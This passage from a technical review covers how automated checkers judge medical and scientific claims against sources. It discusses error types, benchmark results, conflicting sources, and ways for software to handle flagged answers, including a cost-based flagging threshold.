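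GauntletScore's biggest advantage over Reader A was on news summaries of several sentences, most of them correct apart from one detail. It caught 33 of the 57 unsupported summaries, compared with 21 for Reader A. Reading the summary one sentence at a time made the difference in 8 of the 15 cases that GauntletScore got right and Reader A got wrong. The same strictness made it worse at recognizing supported Wikipedia claims, of which it accepted 71%, compared with 88% for Reader A. A sample of the errors suggests that GauntletScore often rejected fair paraphrases.

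GauntletScore also has a fixed rule that compares the numbers in a claim with those in the source. On this benchmark, the rule rejected 107 supported claims and only 29 unsupported ones, although such a rule looks well suited to catching wrong doses.

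## Where checkers err on medical and scientific text

Some wording in medical and scientific texts is easy for a checker to misread. The checker may then accept a claim that the passage rules out (a missed contradiction), flag a claim that the passage supports (a false alarm), or accept a claim that the passage leaves open. The pairs below are illustrative.

| Source of error | Passage | Claim | Correct verdict | Likely mistake |
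|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | The scan showed no evidence of a clot. | The scan showed a clot. | Contradicted | Missed contradiction |
| "No evidence" in research | The trial found no evidence that the drug causes strokes. | The drug does not cause strokes. | Not addressed | Accepts the claim |
| Units | The maximum dose is 0.5 mg a day. | The maximum dose is 500 micrograms a day. | Supported | False alarm |
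| Thresholds | Stop the drug if the heart rate falls below 50. | A patient with a heart rate of 45 should keep taking the drug. | Contradicted | Missed contradiction |
| Patient group | The drug prevented fractures in women but not in men. | The drug prevented fractures in women and men. | Contradicted | Missed contradiction |
| Hedging | The drug may prevent migraine. | The drug prevents migraine. | Not addressed | Accepts the claim |
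| Association | Coffee drinkers had less liver disease. | Coffee prevents liver disease. | Not addressed | Accepts the claim |
| Table row without headings | Nausea: 12%, 4%. (The lost headings were "placebo" and "drug".) | 12% of patients on the drug had nausea. | Contradicted by the full table, not addressed by the row | Missed contradiction |

### Negation, numbers and lost headings

Negation misleads checkers, as it does the searches that Sahoo and colleagues studied. The phrase "no evidence" is especially tricky because it has two uses. A radiologist who reports no evidence of a clot means that the scan looks clear. Researchers who find no evidence of a stroke risk may have studied too few patients to detect one.

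Tests of negation give mixed results. *Can Jev Judge Radiology Reports?* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested the decision model Jev on sentences from radiology reports, some with planted errors. Jev detected findings changed from present to absent with an AUROC of 0.977. The test was fairly easy, because each unaltered sentence also appeared word for word in the report that Jev compared it with.

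Ye, He and colleagues (2026), in *CuraView*, planted seven types of error in hospital discharge summaries and checked them against patient records. For example, they raised a dose of aspirin from 81 mg to 325 mg and changed "no history of diabetes" to "history of diabetes". Their best model, trained on such errors, found 90.9% of the contradictions. Its F1 was about 0.6 for medication and numerical errors, but only 0.154 for negation errors. A detection seems to count towards these F1 scores only if the model also names the error type correctly, so the model may have caught some reversed negations but labelled them diagnosis errors.

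Numerical claims are harder to check when they need more calculation. *Dissecting Clinical Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) tested language models on statements about clinical trials and found that comparing two quantities was among the easiest tasks and deriving a new quantity was the hardest. Judging whether a value is too high or too low also requires a threshold, which the passage may not give. *MedFact* (2025) describes a passage that explained the enzyme AST but omitted its normal range. Models called the claim partially supported, although the evidence could not settle it. They also often failed to match formal medical terms with their everyday names, which can cause false alarms.

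A table row can lose its headings when software cuts a document into chunks. A checker given only "Nausea: 12%, 4%" cannot determine which figure belongs to the drug. If it assigns the first figure to the drug, it will accept the false claim in the table above and flag a correct claim that the figure was 4%. Repeating the headings in every chunk prevents this.

### Altered statements about clinical trials

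NLI4CT (Natural Language Inference for Clinical Trials) tests for several of these errors. It contains 2,400 statements that experts labelled as entailed or contradicted by reports of breast cancer trials. By 2023, the best systems had an F1 of about 85%, but that score did not show whether they understood the statements or had learned superficial patterns.

To find out, Jullien, Valentino and Freitas (2024), in *SemEval-2024 Task 2*, altered the statements and ran a competition. One original statement gave the length of a treatment as 14 days. Changing this to "2 weeks" preserved the meaning, while "3 hours" contradicted the report. Other alterations reworded the whole statement or added an irrelevant medical definition. The competition used two new measures:

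- *Consistency* is the share of alterations that preserve the meaning for which the system keeps its verdict.
- *Faithfulness*, which here has a different sense from agreement with a source, is the share of alterations that change the correct label for which the system changes its verdict. It counts only statements whose original version the system judged correctly.

The two leading systems had an F1 of 0.80 on the original statements. One of them had a faithfulness of 0.90 and a consistency of 0.73, so it changed its verdict after most edits that altered a statement's meaning, but also after more than a quarter of the harmless edits. When the original statement was supported, changing the verdict after a harmless edit was a false alarm. F1 gave little indication of how a system responded to edits. Two other systems both had an F1 of 0.70, but their faithfulness was 0.28 and 0.87.

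NLI4CT has no label for claims that the source doesn't address. *Structured Decomposition for LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives the example of a statement about a gene mutation paired with trial criteria about organ function. The criteria never mention the mutation, but under NLI4CT's rules the statement counts as contradicted. A checker trained on these labels would wrongly flag claims as contradicted whenever the source didn't address them. General models can make the same mistake without such training. *LLMpedia* (2026) includes a rule in its checking prompt that missing evidence never refutes a claim, because a judge without the rule confuses missing evidence with refutation.

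### Claims that are right except for one detail

The newest NLI4CT results come from *When Verification Fails* (Liu, Rao and colleagues, 2026), which tests whether models check every part of a claim. The researchers created about 200 claims in which the trial report supports the main point but a less prominent detail is wrong. For example, a claim might be "The drug prevented fractures, with similar benefits in women and men" when the report found a benefit only in women. GPT-5-mini generated the claims, and people removed those that were ambiguous or accidentally true. The table shows results for three of the eight commercial models.

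| Model | Supported claims accepted | Standard contradictions caught | Contradictions in a lesser detail caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 80.2% | 94.1% | 88.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.7% | 91.6% | 86.2% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 86.1% | 86.6% | 73.9% |

All eight models caught fewer of the new contradictions, by 5 to 14 percentage points. Gemini dropped about as much on scientific tables, from 89.0% to 74.0%, and more on charts, from 87.3% to 60.6%. Stronger models have since replaced these and may do better.

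False alarms were also common. GPT-5.4 missed about 11% of the harder contradictions but rejected almost 20% of the supported claims. A clinic using it as a checker would therefore see many supported statements flagged.

Liu and colleagues then gave the models a list of the relevant facts, which did not consistently help. Explaining how the facts fitted together did help, so the main difficulty was combining evidence. Telling Gemini to list the parts of each claim and require support for every one caught more contradictions, but it also made Gemini reject more supported claims. Training a smaller model on such examples had a similar effect. Both changes made the models stricter but no better at distinguishing supported claims from unsupported ones.

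### Association restated as cause

Jullien, Valentino and Freitas (2025), in *The Knowledge-Reasoning Dissociation*, gave six models ten short passages about trial results, each with a claim that the treatment worked. In one passage, 8 of 20 wounds had healed 14 days after treatment with silver sulfadiazine, and the claim was that the drug speeds up healing. The passage describes no comparison group, so the wounds might have healed as fast without the drug.

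The models' average accuracy on these claims was 0.49. When asked directly whether such a result proves that a treatment works, all except the smallest were right at least 95% of the time, but they did not reliably apply the rule when judging the claims. In one answer to the wound question, a model treated the 40% healing rate as support for faster healing.

The accuracy of 0.49 is hard to interpret because some verdicts scored as errors may be sound. The benchmark labels these claims "contradicted", but a result without a comparison group neither confirms nor refutes the claim, so "not addressed" is the better verdict. The paper describes a "neutral" answer to the wound question as correct, although it labels this type of item "contradiction".

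A second set of ten items, on which average accuracy was 0.04, has a similar problem. In one item, a patient with severe kidney disease takes a high dose of metformin, a diabetes drug, and the claim is that the treatment will help. The prescription is dangerous, but the passage does not include that fact, so a checker told to use only the passage would have no basis for reporting a contradiction. The result is more relevant to systems that give medical advice than to those that check for contradictions.

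*Compartmentalised Agentic Reasoning for Clinical NLI* (Jullien, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up with 20 items for each type of reasoning, gave models a separate procedure for each type. Accuracy on the causal items rose to as much as 98.0%. The causal procedure counts an unsupported causal claim as a contradiction, so some of the gain may come from telling the models how the benchmark labels its items.

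### Flags that point to the wrong words

A flag is more useful if it shows which words are wrong. In *MedHal-Loc*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested whether detectors can do this. They took 300 medical statements that the evidence supported and had a language model plant one error in each. There were 75 errors of each type: swapped medical terms, altered relations, wrong mechanisms and invented facts. They could score 295 of the 300 statements.

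Four of the detectors divide a text into units and rank them by how suspicious they look. A detector scores a hit when its top-ranked unit overlaps the planted error. Long units are more likely to overlap the error by chance, so the table also shows how often a randomly chosen unit would do so.

| Detector | Unit | Hits | Hits expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdaTriple | Subject–relation–object triple | 39.3% | 36.0% |
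| Simple NLI model | Clause | 62.0% | 41.7% |
| SelfCheckGPT | Sentence | 81.4% | 68.7% |
| FAVA | Marked span of words | 55.3% | about 18.8% |

Three of the detectors did much better than chance, but AdaTriple, which Chen and colleagues had built earlier, did not. For about 41% of the statements, none of the triples it extracted overlapped the error, so it could not have located the error.

Yet AdaTriple had the second-best average F1 of five systems at detecting whether a text contained an error, 0.609 compared with 0.611 for the best. Neither score is high, since a system that flags every text has an F1 of 0.667 when half the texts contain errors. Still, a detector can rank near the top even when the words it highlights are no better than a random choice. A clinician who sees the wrong phrase highlighted might check it, find nothing wrong and dismiss a correct flag.

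The planted errors were easier to trace to specific words than natural ones. Chen and colleagues also had three language models mark the wrong words in 40 existing examples of medical hallucinations. A human expert reviewed 18 of these and accepted the marked words in only one. Most of the errors reversed a study's whole conclusion, so no single phrase was wrong. For such errors, showing the claim beside the source sentence that contradicts it is probably more useful than highlighting a few words.

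### Checkers that answer from memory

A checker may also judge a claim by what it learned in training instead of by the passage. Suppose a clinic lowers its usual starting dose of a drug from 40 mg to 20 mg, but an answer still gives 40 mg. A checker whose training data mostly gave the old dose might accept that answer despite the new guideline, or flag a correct answer of 20 mg. Ordinary accuracy tests rarely reveal this fault, because what a checker learned in training usually agrees with the evidence.

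Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*, tested for it by removing evidence:

1. The model receives a claim and a set of numbered sentences. It gives a verdict and cites the sentences that justify it.
2. The researchers delete the cited sentences and ask again.
3. They repeat this for four rounds of deletion.

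Once the relevant evidence is gone, the model should switch to "not enough information", but many models did not. In one example, the researchers deleted the sentence that supported the claim that Queen is a British rock band formed in London. The model kept its verdict and cited an unrelated sentence.

The study measures how far accuracy falls. "Accuracy" still means giving the original correct verdict, so a large fall is good. The table shows the results on SciFact, the set of scientific claims and abstracts.

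| Model | Accuracy with all evidence | Fall after one deletion | Fall after four deletions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 83.4% | 62.8% | 99.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 82.7% | 47.7% | 93.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, standard fact-checking training | 90.0% | 9.8% | 15.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, training with deleted evidence | 89.4% | 92.2% | 100% |

Standard training made Llama more accurate but almost insensitive to the evidence. After four deletions, it still gave the original correct verdict on about 76% of the claims. Results on a set of COVID-19 claims were similar, with falls of 9.2% and 18.3%. The training data, which came from FEVER, the collection of claims for checking against Wikipedia, help explain this. Deng and colleagues left out the claims for which "not enough information" was the right answer, so the training included no examples of that verdict.

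To remedy this, they trained the model on each claim twice, once with all the evidence and once without the relevant sentences, in which case the correct output is "not enough information". This made the model much more sensitive to deletions on all four datasets they tested. Accuracy usually fell only slightly, but on climate claims it was 74.9%, compared with 84.5% after standard training.

A model may keep its verdict after the first deletion because the remaining sentences still settle the claim, rather than because it is using its memory. On SciFact, the untrained models changed nearly all their verdicts by the fourth round, which suggests that leftover evidence explains part of the delay. Memory is a more likely explanation on the Wikipedia claims, where GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell by only 78.2% after four deletions.

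The study also removed evidence without adding any that contradicted the claim. It therefore shows whether a model can recognise that a passage doesn't address a claim, but not how often a model relies on its memory instead of a passage that contradicts the claim. A clinic could test both on its own checker by deleting the cited sentence from some passages and reversing its meaning in others.

*Faithful by Design* (2026), which examined summaries of clinical trials, notes that an invented claim can also get a normal NLI entailment score if it is medically plausible and doesn't contradict the trial record.

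### When a clinical inference looks like an invention

A strict checker can mistake sound medical reasoning for fabrication. *Beyond Literal Summarization* (2026), by Augnito Research, examined notes that a language model had written from 100 conversations between doctors and patients. One judge, also a language model, had instructions to flag anything the conversation did not explicitly state, and it flagged an average of 35.2% of the claims in a note. A second judge, which could look up medical terms and accept reasonable inferences, flagged 9.1%, compared with 10.4% for human annotators.

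| Type of claim | In the conversation | In the note | Second judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different name | Zestril | Lisinopril | Accepts |
| Paraphrase | Pain after eating | Postprandial pain | Accepts |
| Inference | Burning stomach pain, daily ibuprofen | Peptic ulcer disease | Accepts |
| Invention | Nothing relevant | Family history of colorectal cancer | Rejects |
| Contradiction | Allergy to penicillin only | Allergy to sulfonamides | Rejects |

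The case for a looser standard is strongest for the first two rows. Zestril is a brand name for lisinopril, so the conversation supports the claim and flagging it is a mistake. The argument for accepting inferences is that doctors are expected to interpret what patients tell them. If developers penalise every inference, models may learn to leave useful diagnoses out of their notes.

The second judge and the human annotators flagged claims at closely matching average rates, but this is limited evidence that they agree on individual claims, because two judges can each flag about 10% of claims without flagging the same ones.

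The paper's sample note also shows how real errors can pass under a looser standard. The patient says he smoked for about fifteen years, and the note records a "15 pack-year history". A pack-year means smoking one pack a day for a year, but the patient never says how much he smoked. At half a pack a day, the correct figure would be 7.5. The note also includes advice to consider a referral to a specialist if the symptoms persist. The doctor never mentions a referral, but the second judge accepted the advice because guidelines recommend it. A later reader could mistake it for the doctor's plan.

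The diagnosis has a similar problem. In the conversation, the doctor orders tests but doesn't name a disease. The note lists peptic ulcer disease without "likely" or "suspected", and the second judge accepted that too. The inference may be reasonable, but the note states a possibility as a firm finding.

Much of the dispute arises because both judges had only two labels. With a third, the ulcer diagnosis would be "not addressed". A checker could treat synonyms as supported and mark inferences separately for the doctor to confirm. That works for clinical notes because the doctor was present and can correct wrong inferences. A patient who gets an answer based on a drug leaflet usually cannot judge whether an inference is sound, so a stricter standard is safer there, even if it causes more false alarms.

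## When sources disagree or are wrong

Even a checker that reads every passage correctly cannot detect an error in the source itself. With the earlier example of a faulty leaflet that permits propranolol in asthma, it would give these verdicts:

| Answer | Verdict against the faulty leaflet | True? |
|---|---|---|
| People with mild asthma can take propranolol. | Supported | No |
| People with asthma must not take propranolol. | Contradicted | Yes |

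If a leaflet contains a dangerous error, an answer that repeats the error reaches the patient without a flag. The checker flags correct advice because it contradicts the leaflet, and a clinician who trusts the flag might replace that advice with the leaflet's error.

If a leaflet allows a drug and a guideline forbids it, an answer that says the drug can be used is both supported and contradicted. Suppose the leaflet gives a support score of 0.95 and the guideline gives a contradiction score of 0.96. A checker that reports only the higher score returns "contradicted" and hides the disagreement. High scores for opposite verdicts suggest that the sources conflict, and a system can report this as a separate result.

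### Models that resist a false document

A model can sometimes give the right answer despite a false document. The HealthContradict dataset, on which Han and colleagues tested confidence scores, also measures this ability. Zhang, Bornet and colleagues (2025) built it from health questions in three earlier TREC evaluations. Experts had answered each question yes or no based on scientific evidence and had labelled web pages by the answer they supported. Zhang and colleagues paired pages that gave opposite answers to the same question, using each page only once. The 920 pairs cover only 81 questions, such as whether coffee can help people lose weight, so the results are less certain than they would be with 920 different questions.

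The table shows the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B and of Meditron3-8B, a version of it with further medical training.

| Evidence in the prompt | Llama-3.1-8B | Meditron3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.9% | 82.4% |
| Correct document only | 70.0% | 91.1% |
| Incorrect document only | 37.8% | 60.8% |
| Both, correct one first | 59.6% | 79.6% |
| Both, incorrect one first | 54.4% | 79.8% |

The medical model did better in every condition, and its lead was much larger with documents than without. Among the items that each model had answered correctly from memory, the incorrect document misled Meditron3-8B on 31.9% and Llama on 58.7%. But the right answer was "no" for 73.5% of the items, so a model that always answered "no" would have scored within about six points of Meditron3-8B on mixed evidence.

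Medical training did not always make a model more resistant to incorrect documents. A medically trained version of Qwen2.5-7B scored 41.5% with only the incorrect document, compared with 54.7% for its base model. Llama did worse with the correct document than with none, which suggests that it struggled with the web pages themselves, which averaged 2,347 words. Some of Meditron3-8B's advantage may therefore come from reading long pages better.

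The prompts told the models to answer from the document, so every correct answer in the incorrect-only condition violated the instruction and contradicted the document. A contradiction check should flag all of these answers.

Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, tested more extreme errors. They took 203 questions about clinical trials and replaced the treatment, in both the question and the trial reports, with a made-up word, an unrelated medicine, an everyday object or a toxic substance such as heroin. The nine models they tested mostly answered as if the altered trials were valid. In one model's reasoning, a "SIM card" might be a flat, possibly absorbable material. Even with a prompt that urged scepticism, the rate of "uncertain" answers was on average less than 13 percentage points higher for the altered treatments than for the real ones in every model.

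The questions asked what the given studies showed, so it was reasonable for the models to report the direction of the result. The more serious fault was that the models rarely warned that the evidence was absurd or dangerous, and a contradiction check would not detect that omission.

### Three kinds of disagreement

When sources seem to conflict, the right response depends on why they differ. These examples are illustrative:

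| Reason | Example | Suitable response |
|---|---|---|
| Outdated source | An old leaflet permits a drug in pregnancy, and its replacement forbids it. | Follow the current leaflet. |
| Different populations or conditions | A drug prevents migraine in adults but not in children. | Give each finding with the group it applies to. |
| Real scientific disagreement | Two similar trials in similar patients reach opposite results. | Report the disagreement and how strong each side is. |

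Real disagreement may be by far the least common reason that research abstracts appear to conflict. *Biomedical Evidence Conflicts* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) collected 88,617 questions about pairs such as a drug and a disease for which a knowledge graph recorded both positive and negative relations. A language model then read two to four abstracts for each question. It classified the findings as compatible in 37% of cases and attributed the apparent conflict to differences in study conditions in another 51%. It classified only 10% as real, unresolved conflicts, such as rat studies with opposite findings on whether the hormone ANP stimulates or inhibits renin. In the remaining 3%, the abstracts did not answer the question.

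These labels are fairly reliable. Two reviewers checked a sample of 5,000 questions and both fully approved 83% of them. Eight models, including the one that had labelled the full collection, tended to understate conflict when sorting the final benchmark. They labelled 34.9% of the real conflicts as merely apparent and 29.7% of the apparent ones as compatible.

A model must decide whether two findings are comparable before it can decide whether they conflict, and its expectations can interfere. Zeevi, Jensen and Strome (2026) tested this with an artificial puzzle in *When Scientific Contradictions Are Lost in Translation*. Twelve laboratories reported shared experiments, but some laboratories' records had every increase and decrease swapped, and the model had to work out which laboratories these were. The best solution satisfied 23 of 24 logical constraints, while a rival solution satisfied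 22 but fitted expected biology better.

Claude Opus 5 found the best solution in 96% of cases when given the bare constraints. When the same constraints were written as scientific prose, it found the best solution in 27% of cases and chose the rival solution in 71%. Removing the biological expectation raised its success to 79%. GPT-5.6 Sol was less affected. It found the best solution in 90% of cases with bare constraints, 65% with prose and 77% without the expectation, but the increase from 65% to 77% was not statistically significant.

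In a separate comparison where the prompt asked for a formal solution, adding one sentence saying that two laboratories had performed each experiment raised Claude's success rate from 44% to 92%. This suggests that software with information about which findings are comparable should give it to the model.

### What conflicting abstracts do to answers

Javadi, Mirabi and colleagues (2025), in *Contradictions in Context*, tried to measure how conflict between sources affects medical answers. They turned six standard headings from each of 1,476 Australian medicine leaflets into questions, such as "Are there any side effects of ABACAVIR?", and used the leaflet text as the correct answer. For each question, they searched PubMed for abstracts from 1975 to 2025 and kept up to 20, spread across publication years.

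An NLI model then scored the conflict between each pair of abstracts. It compared only sentences with similar embeddings, and the highest probability of contradiction became the score for the pair:

> conflict(a, b) = max P(contradiction) over similar sentence pairs from a and b

Each abstract's score was its average conflict with the other abstracts found for the same question. Five language models answered each question using five abstracts, which were chosen in three different ways. The table shows averages over the five models, calculated from the published results. Word overlap is measured with ROUGE-1, which counts words shared with the leaflet, and similarity of meaning is measured by comparing embeddings.

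| Abstracts in the prompt | Word overlap | Similarity of meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Most similar to the question | 0.131 | 0.554 |
| Least contradictory | 0.118 | 0.537 |
| Most contradictory | 0.114 | 0.525 |

Javadi and colleagues report that contradictory abstracts lowered word overlap by 18.2%, but their results show a fall of about 12%. Roughly three quarters of that fall also occurred with the least contradictory abstracts, so contradiction cannot be its main cause. The difference between the least and most contradictory sets, about 4%, is a better estimate of the effect of contradiction.

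Even that estimate is uncertain. More than half of the abstracts had an average conflict score above 0.6. This is more likely to reflect false alarms, produced by taking the highest score from many sentence pairs, than real contradictions between a typical abstract and most of the others on the same question. The share of high scores also rose after 2000, but longer abstracts would have the same effect, because they contain more sentences to compare.

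The study does not isolate the effect of outdated evidence, because no condition compared old abstracts with new ones. The score used to choose the "most similar" abstracts also favoured recent ones, so recency may explain part of the advantage of the chosen abstracts. Word overlap with a leaflet is a weak measure of accuracy, because an answer can share most of its words with a warning and still reverse its meaning.

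### Comparing sources before answering

A system can look for conflicts among its sources before it writes an answer, but checking every pair of passages takes far more work than checking the answer. With 16 passages of ten sentences each, checking all 120 pairs takes 12,000 sentence comparisons, while checking an answer with ten claims takes the 1,600 calculated earlier.

An option that takes less computation is to have a language model read all the passages together and name the kind of conflict. *DRAGged into Conflicts* (Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 458 general questions with Google search results. It defined a suitable response to each kind of conflict, such as preferring recent figures to outdated ones or summarising both sides of a dispute neutrally. The table shows how often Gemini 2.5 Flash responded suitably, as rated by a judge model whose ratings matched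 people's 89% of the time.

| Kind of conflict | Ordinary prompt | Model names the kind first | Researchers supply the correct kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.4% | 74.7% | 90.1% |
| Complementary answers | 83.3% | 83.3% | 94.7% |
| Outdated or false source | 74.2% | 75.8% | 80.3% |
| Conflicting opinions or findings | 36.2% | 73.3% | 87.9% |

Naming the kind of conflict first doubled the success rate on real disagreements, but it required an extra model call and made answers slightly worse when no conflict existed. It barely helped with outdated or false sources, though the annotators found only five questions involving false information in the whole set. The best model in the study identified the right kind of conflict only 65.3% of the time, which limits what this approach can achieve. Newer models may do better, and results on medical questions could differ.

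### Weighing date, study design and authority

Once a system has found a conflict, it can give more weight to the better source. Systematic reviewers do this when they combine many studies, and they sometimes reach a conclusion that no single study supports, for example by pooling small trials or discounting poorly designed ones.

Polzak, Lozano and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?*, gave 24 models the studies behind 100 systematic reviews published by Cochrane. The best model, DeepSeek V3, matched the reviewers on 62.4% of 284 questions. It matched them 92% of the time when every study supported their answer, but only 41% when none did. A prompt that told models to describe each study's design and grade its evidence did not remove this pattern. The gap is probably somewhat exaggerated, because DeepSeek V3 itself judged which answer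 each study supported, and a study it misread would count as disagreeing with the reviewers.

CLEAR, a system by Wang, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *CLEAR*, builds the weighing into separate steps:

1. A model answers the question three times: from memory, from a local collection of medical texts and from a web search.
2. It rates the web sources as high, medium or low quality by their authority, date and type of content.
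3. It compares the three answers and their evidence. If memory and the local texts agree, a different answer from the web replaces theirs only if credible evidence directly addresses the disagreement.
4. If the conflict remains, the system searches again for evidence on that specific point.

The table compares the standard version of CLEAR with the best simpler method, which was either answering from memory or ordinary RAG.

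| Test | Model | Best simpler method | CLEAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist exam questions | o3-mini | 84.1 | 85.0 |
| Specialist exam questions | Qwen-3.5-9B | 66.9 | 73.7 |
| Patient cases | o3-mini | 71.3 | 82.4 |
| Patient cases | Qwen-3.5-9B | 61.1 | 74.7 |
| Hard health conversations | o3-mini | 33.3 | 24.2 |
| Hard health conversations | Qwen-3.5-9B | 31.8 | 34.4 |

CLEAR had access to GPT-4o's web search and the simpler methods did not, so these gains do not come from weighing alone. In a separate, more informative test, o3-mini answered three sets of multiple-choice questions with 87.5% accuracy from memory, 83.2% with web search alone and 88.3% with the full system. The weighing apparently prevented the loss of accuracy from unfiltered web search, but the full system improved on memory by less than a percentage point. That gain required generating at least three answers to every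 question and comparing them. In another test on 2,428 questions, the system ran 123 follow-up searches and accepted a revised answer after 12 of them.

Weighing sources by date, authority or number can also mislead. Always preferring the newest source could let a small new trial override a large older one. Preferring authoritative sources would not expose the faulty propranolol leaflet if an official body had published it. Counting sources is risky because, as Peng and Feng argue, corroboration requires independent evidence, and ten web pages that repeat one study add no evidence to it.

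A model may not grade evidence reliably when asked. *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* (2026) reports that researchers can recover the strength of evidence from a model's internal activity but not from the grades it states. Where possible, a system should take dates and study types from database records.

### Showing both sides or abstaining

Researchers disagree about how to answer when scientific findings really conflict. Cattan and colleagues want a neutral summary of both sides, while Zhang, Ma and colleagues want one main conclusion, with the opposing findings listed as limitations. Zhang, Ma and colleagues told eight models which questions involved a real conflict and how to answer them, but the models matched the reviewers' conclusion on only 4.1% to 33.9% of these questions. An automatic analysis attributed 69% of the failures to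 answers that did not commit to a main conclusion.

Some of those failures might count as good answers under Cattan's standard. However, the benchmark kept only conflicts in which reviewers found one side clearly better supported, for example when a randomised trial contradicted a preliminary laboratory test. A neutral summary of such a conflict makes weak evidence look as good as strong evidence. Neutrality is more appropriate when both sides have about equally strong evidence, although it still leaves the reader to decide what to do.

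When an answer shows both sides, the checker must compare each claim with the document it names. For example, "The 2015 leaflet permits the drug, but the 2025 guideline forbids it" contains two claims. If the checker compares both with all the documents, it may flag two accurate statements as contradictions. Writing such an answer also requires a search that finds the opposing evidence, which was the aim of Task A in the BioGen track.

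Abstaining is safer when the conflict matters and the system cannot resolve it. *EvidentialRAG* (Hossain, Shayoni and Mridha, 2026) describes a system that estimates how far the passages support each possible answer, then answers directly, acknowledges the conflict in its answer, or abstains. The system improved behaviour under conflict on general questions and remained competitive on ordinary ones. For health questions, the best direct evidence is from Han and colleagues, whose learned risk score selected safer answers than confidence alone in the hardest conditions.

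A system that abstained at every sign of conflict would withhold many answers that it could have given by naming the patient group they apply to. Some models have the opposite problem. In tests by Zhang, Ma and colleagues, MedGemma-27B and the model it is based on responded appropriately only 53% to 56% of the time when the abstracts did not settle a question, compared with over 95% for several other models. Abstaining when sources conflict also doesn't help if every retrieved source contains the same error, because there is no disagreement to detect.

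### Searching the literature for conflicts

A conflict between scientific papers can be a useful discovery in itself. In 2024 the non-profit laboratory FutureHouse built ContraCrow to look for such conflicts. *Language agents achieve superhuman synthesis of scientific knowledge* (Skarlinski, Cox and colleagues, 2024) describes how ContraCrow extracts the claims from a paper and passes each to PaperQA2, which searches the scientific literature and rates how strongly other papers contradict the claim. A rating of 8 or more out of 10 counts as a contradiction.

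The researchers first tested ContraCrow on an equal number of true and false statements, made from questions with known answers. It had a precision of 88% and an overall accuracy of 73%, and it wrongly flagged 7% of the true statements. Together, these results imply that it caught only about half of the false ones. It also recognised a lack of evidence for 98% of 42 claims that, as far as the researchers knew, nobody had studied.

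In a run on 93 biology papers, ContraCrow found an average of 2.34 contradicted claims per paper, out of about 35. Experts reviewed 100 of the flagged claims along with ContraCrow's evidence and reasoning, and agreed with 70%. They agreed no more often with claims rated 9 or 10 than with those rated 8, so the rating was not a useful guide to which flags to trust.

Seeing ContraCrow's reasoning may have swayed the experts. In a second test, experts judged claims from the same passages without seeing its reasoning. They agreed with one another on 75.5% of the claims but with ContraCrow on only 60.4%. The paper describes 1.64 confirmed contradictions per paper as a lower bound for biology, but this figure uses the 70% from the first test, so it could be too high.

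A contradiction found this way does not show which paper is wrong. One flagged claim, from 1985, was that a protein called GBP occurs only in the fluid inside cells. Later studies found it in other parts of the cell, so the claim was outdated. In another flagged case, one study of colorectal cancer linked the protein LEF1 to longer survival and another linked it to shorter survival. That looks more like a real disagreement, though differences between the patients could also explain it.

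The models behind ContraCrow are long out of date. At one to three dollars per query, checking 35 claims would have cost $35 to $105 per paper. Later work has tested newer models on the related task of finding contradictions within a single paper. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) covers research on how microbes may cause cancer. Experts had identified 13 contradictions in the full texts. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 were the only models to find any of these, and they found just one. But GPT-5 found five contradictions that the human evaluator had missed, and Gemini 2.5 Pro found three, so a model may be more useful as a second reader than as a replacement for a human one.

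## What to do with a flagged answer

When a checker flags a claim, the software can respond in five main ways, which developers can combine.

| Response | What happens | When it fits | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block the claim | The software deletes the claim and sends the rest of the answer. | The answer is complete without the claim. | The deleted claim may have been a correct warning. |
| Abstain | The software withholds the whole answer and tells the reader why. | An error could do serious harm and nobody is available to check. | The reader gets no help, or turns to a less careful system. |
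| Rewrite | A model changes the claim to match the source, and the checker tests it again. | The source is current and the correction is simple, such as a dose. | The source may be wrong, and rewriting can spoil correct claims. |
| Show the conflicting passage | The reader sees the claim beside the sentence that contradicts it. | The reader can judge the conflict, as a clinician usually can. | A busy reader may skip it. |
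| Send to a person | A clinician or pharmacist decides before the answer goes out. | The stakes are high and the reader can wait. | Reviewers run out of time. |

Deleting a contradicted claim is often not enough. If the software removed "People with mild asthma can take propranolol safely" from the earlier answer, the rest would still recommend the drug for migraine, and a patient with asthma would see no warning. When a source contradicts a claim, the source usually contains something the reader needs to know, so the answer should include that information.

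Rewriting a flagged answer to match its source works only if the source is right. If a leaflet wrongly says that people with asthma can take propranolol, an automatic rewrite would replace a correct warning with the leaflet's error. Showing the leaflet's sentence to a pharmacist would give them a chance to notice the mistake.

If a claim is flagged because the source doesn't address it, the software has no conflicting passage to show. It can search again, or keep the claim and label it as not coming from the source.

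### How likely a contradiction must be to justify a flag

A checker that returns a probability needs a threshold for flagging, and the right threshold depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Let p be the probability that the source contradicts a claim. Flagging the claim has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C(false alarm), and passing it has an expected cost of p × C(miss). Flagging is therefore cheaper when

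> p × C(miss) > (1 − p) × C(false alarm)

which rearranges to

> p > C(false alarm) / (C(false alarm) + C(miss))

If a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/51, or about 2%. If they are equally bad, it is 50%. A reversed contraindication and a wrong publication year should therefore have different thresholds.

The threshold for flagging an answer also depends on what the system does next, because withholding a sound answer does more harm than showing a source passage needlessly. If it does ten times as much harm, missing a contradiction is only five times as harmful as withholding a sound answer, and a system that can only withhold answers should do so when the probability of a contradiction reaches about 17%.

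The formula assumes that flagging a real contradiction always prevents the harm. If reviewers act on only a share r of those flags, the condition becomes

> p > C(false alarm) / (C(false alarm) + r × C(miss))

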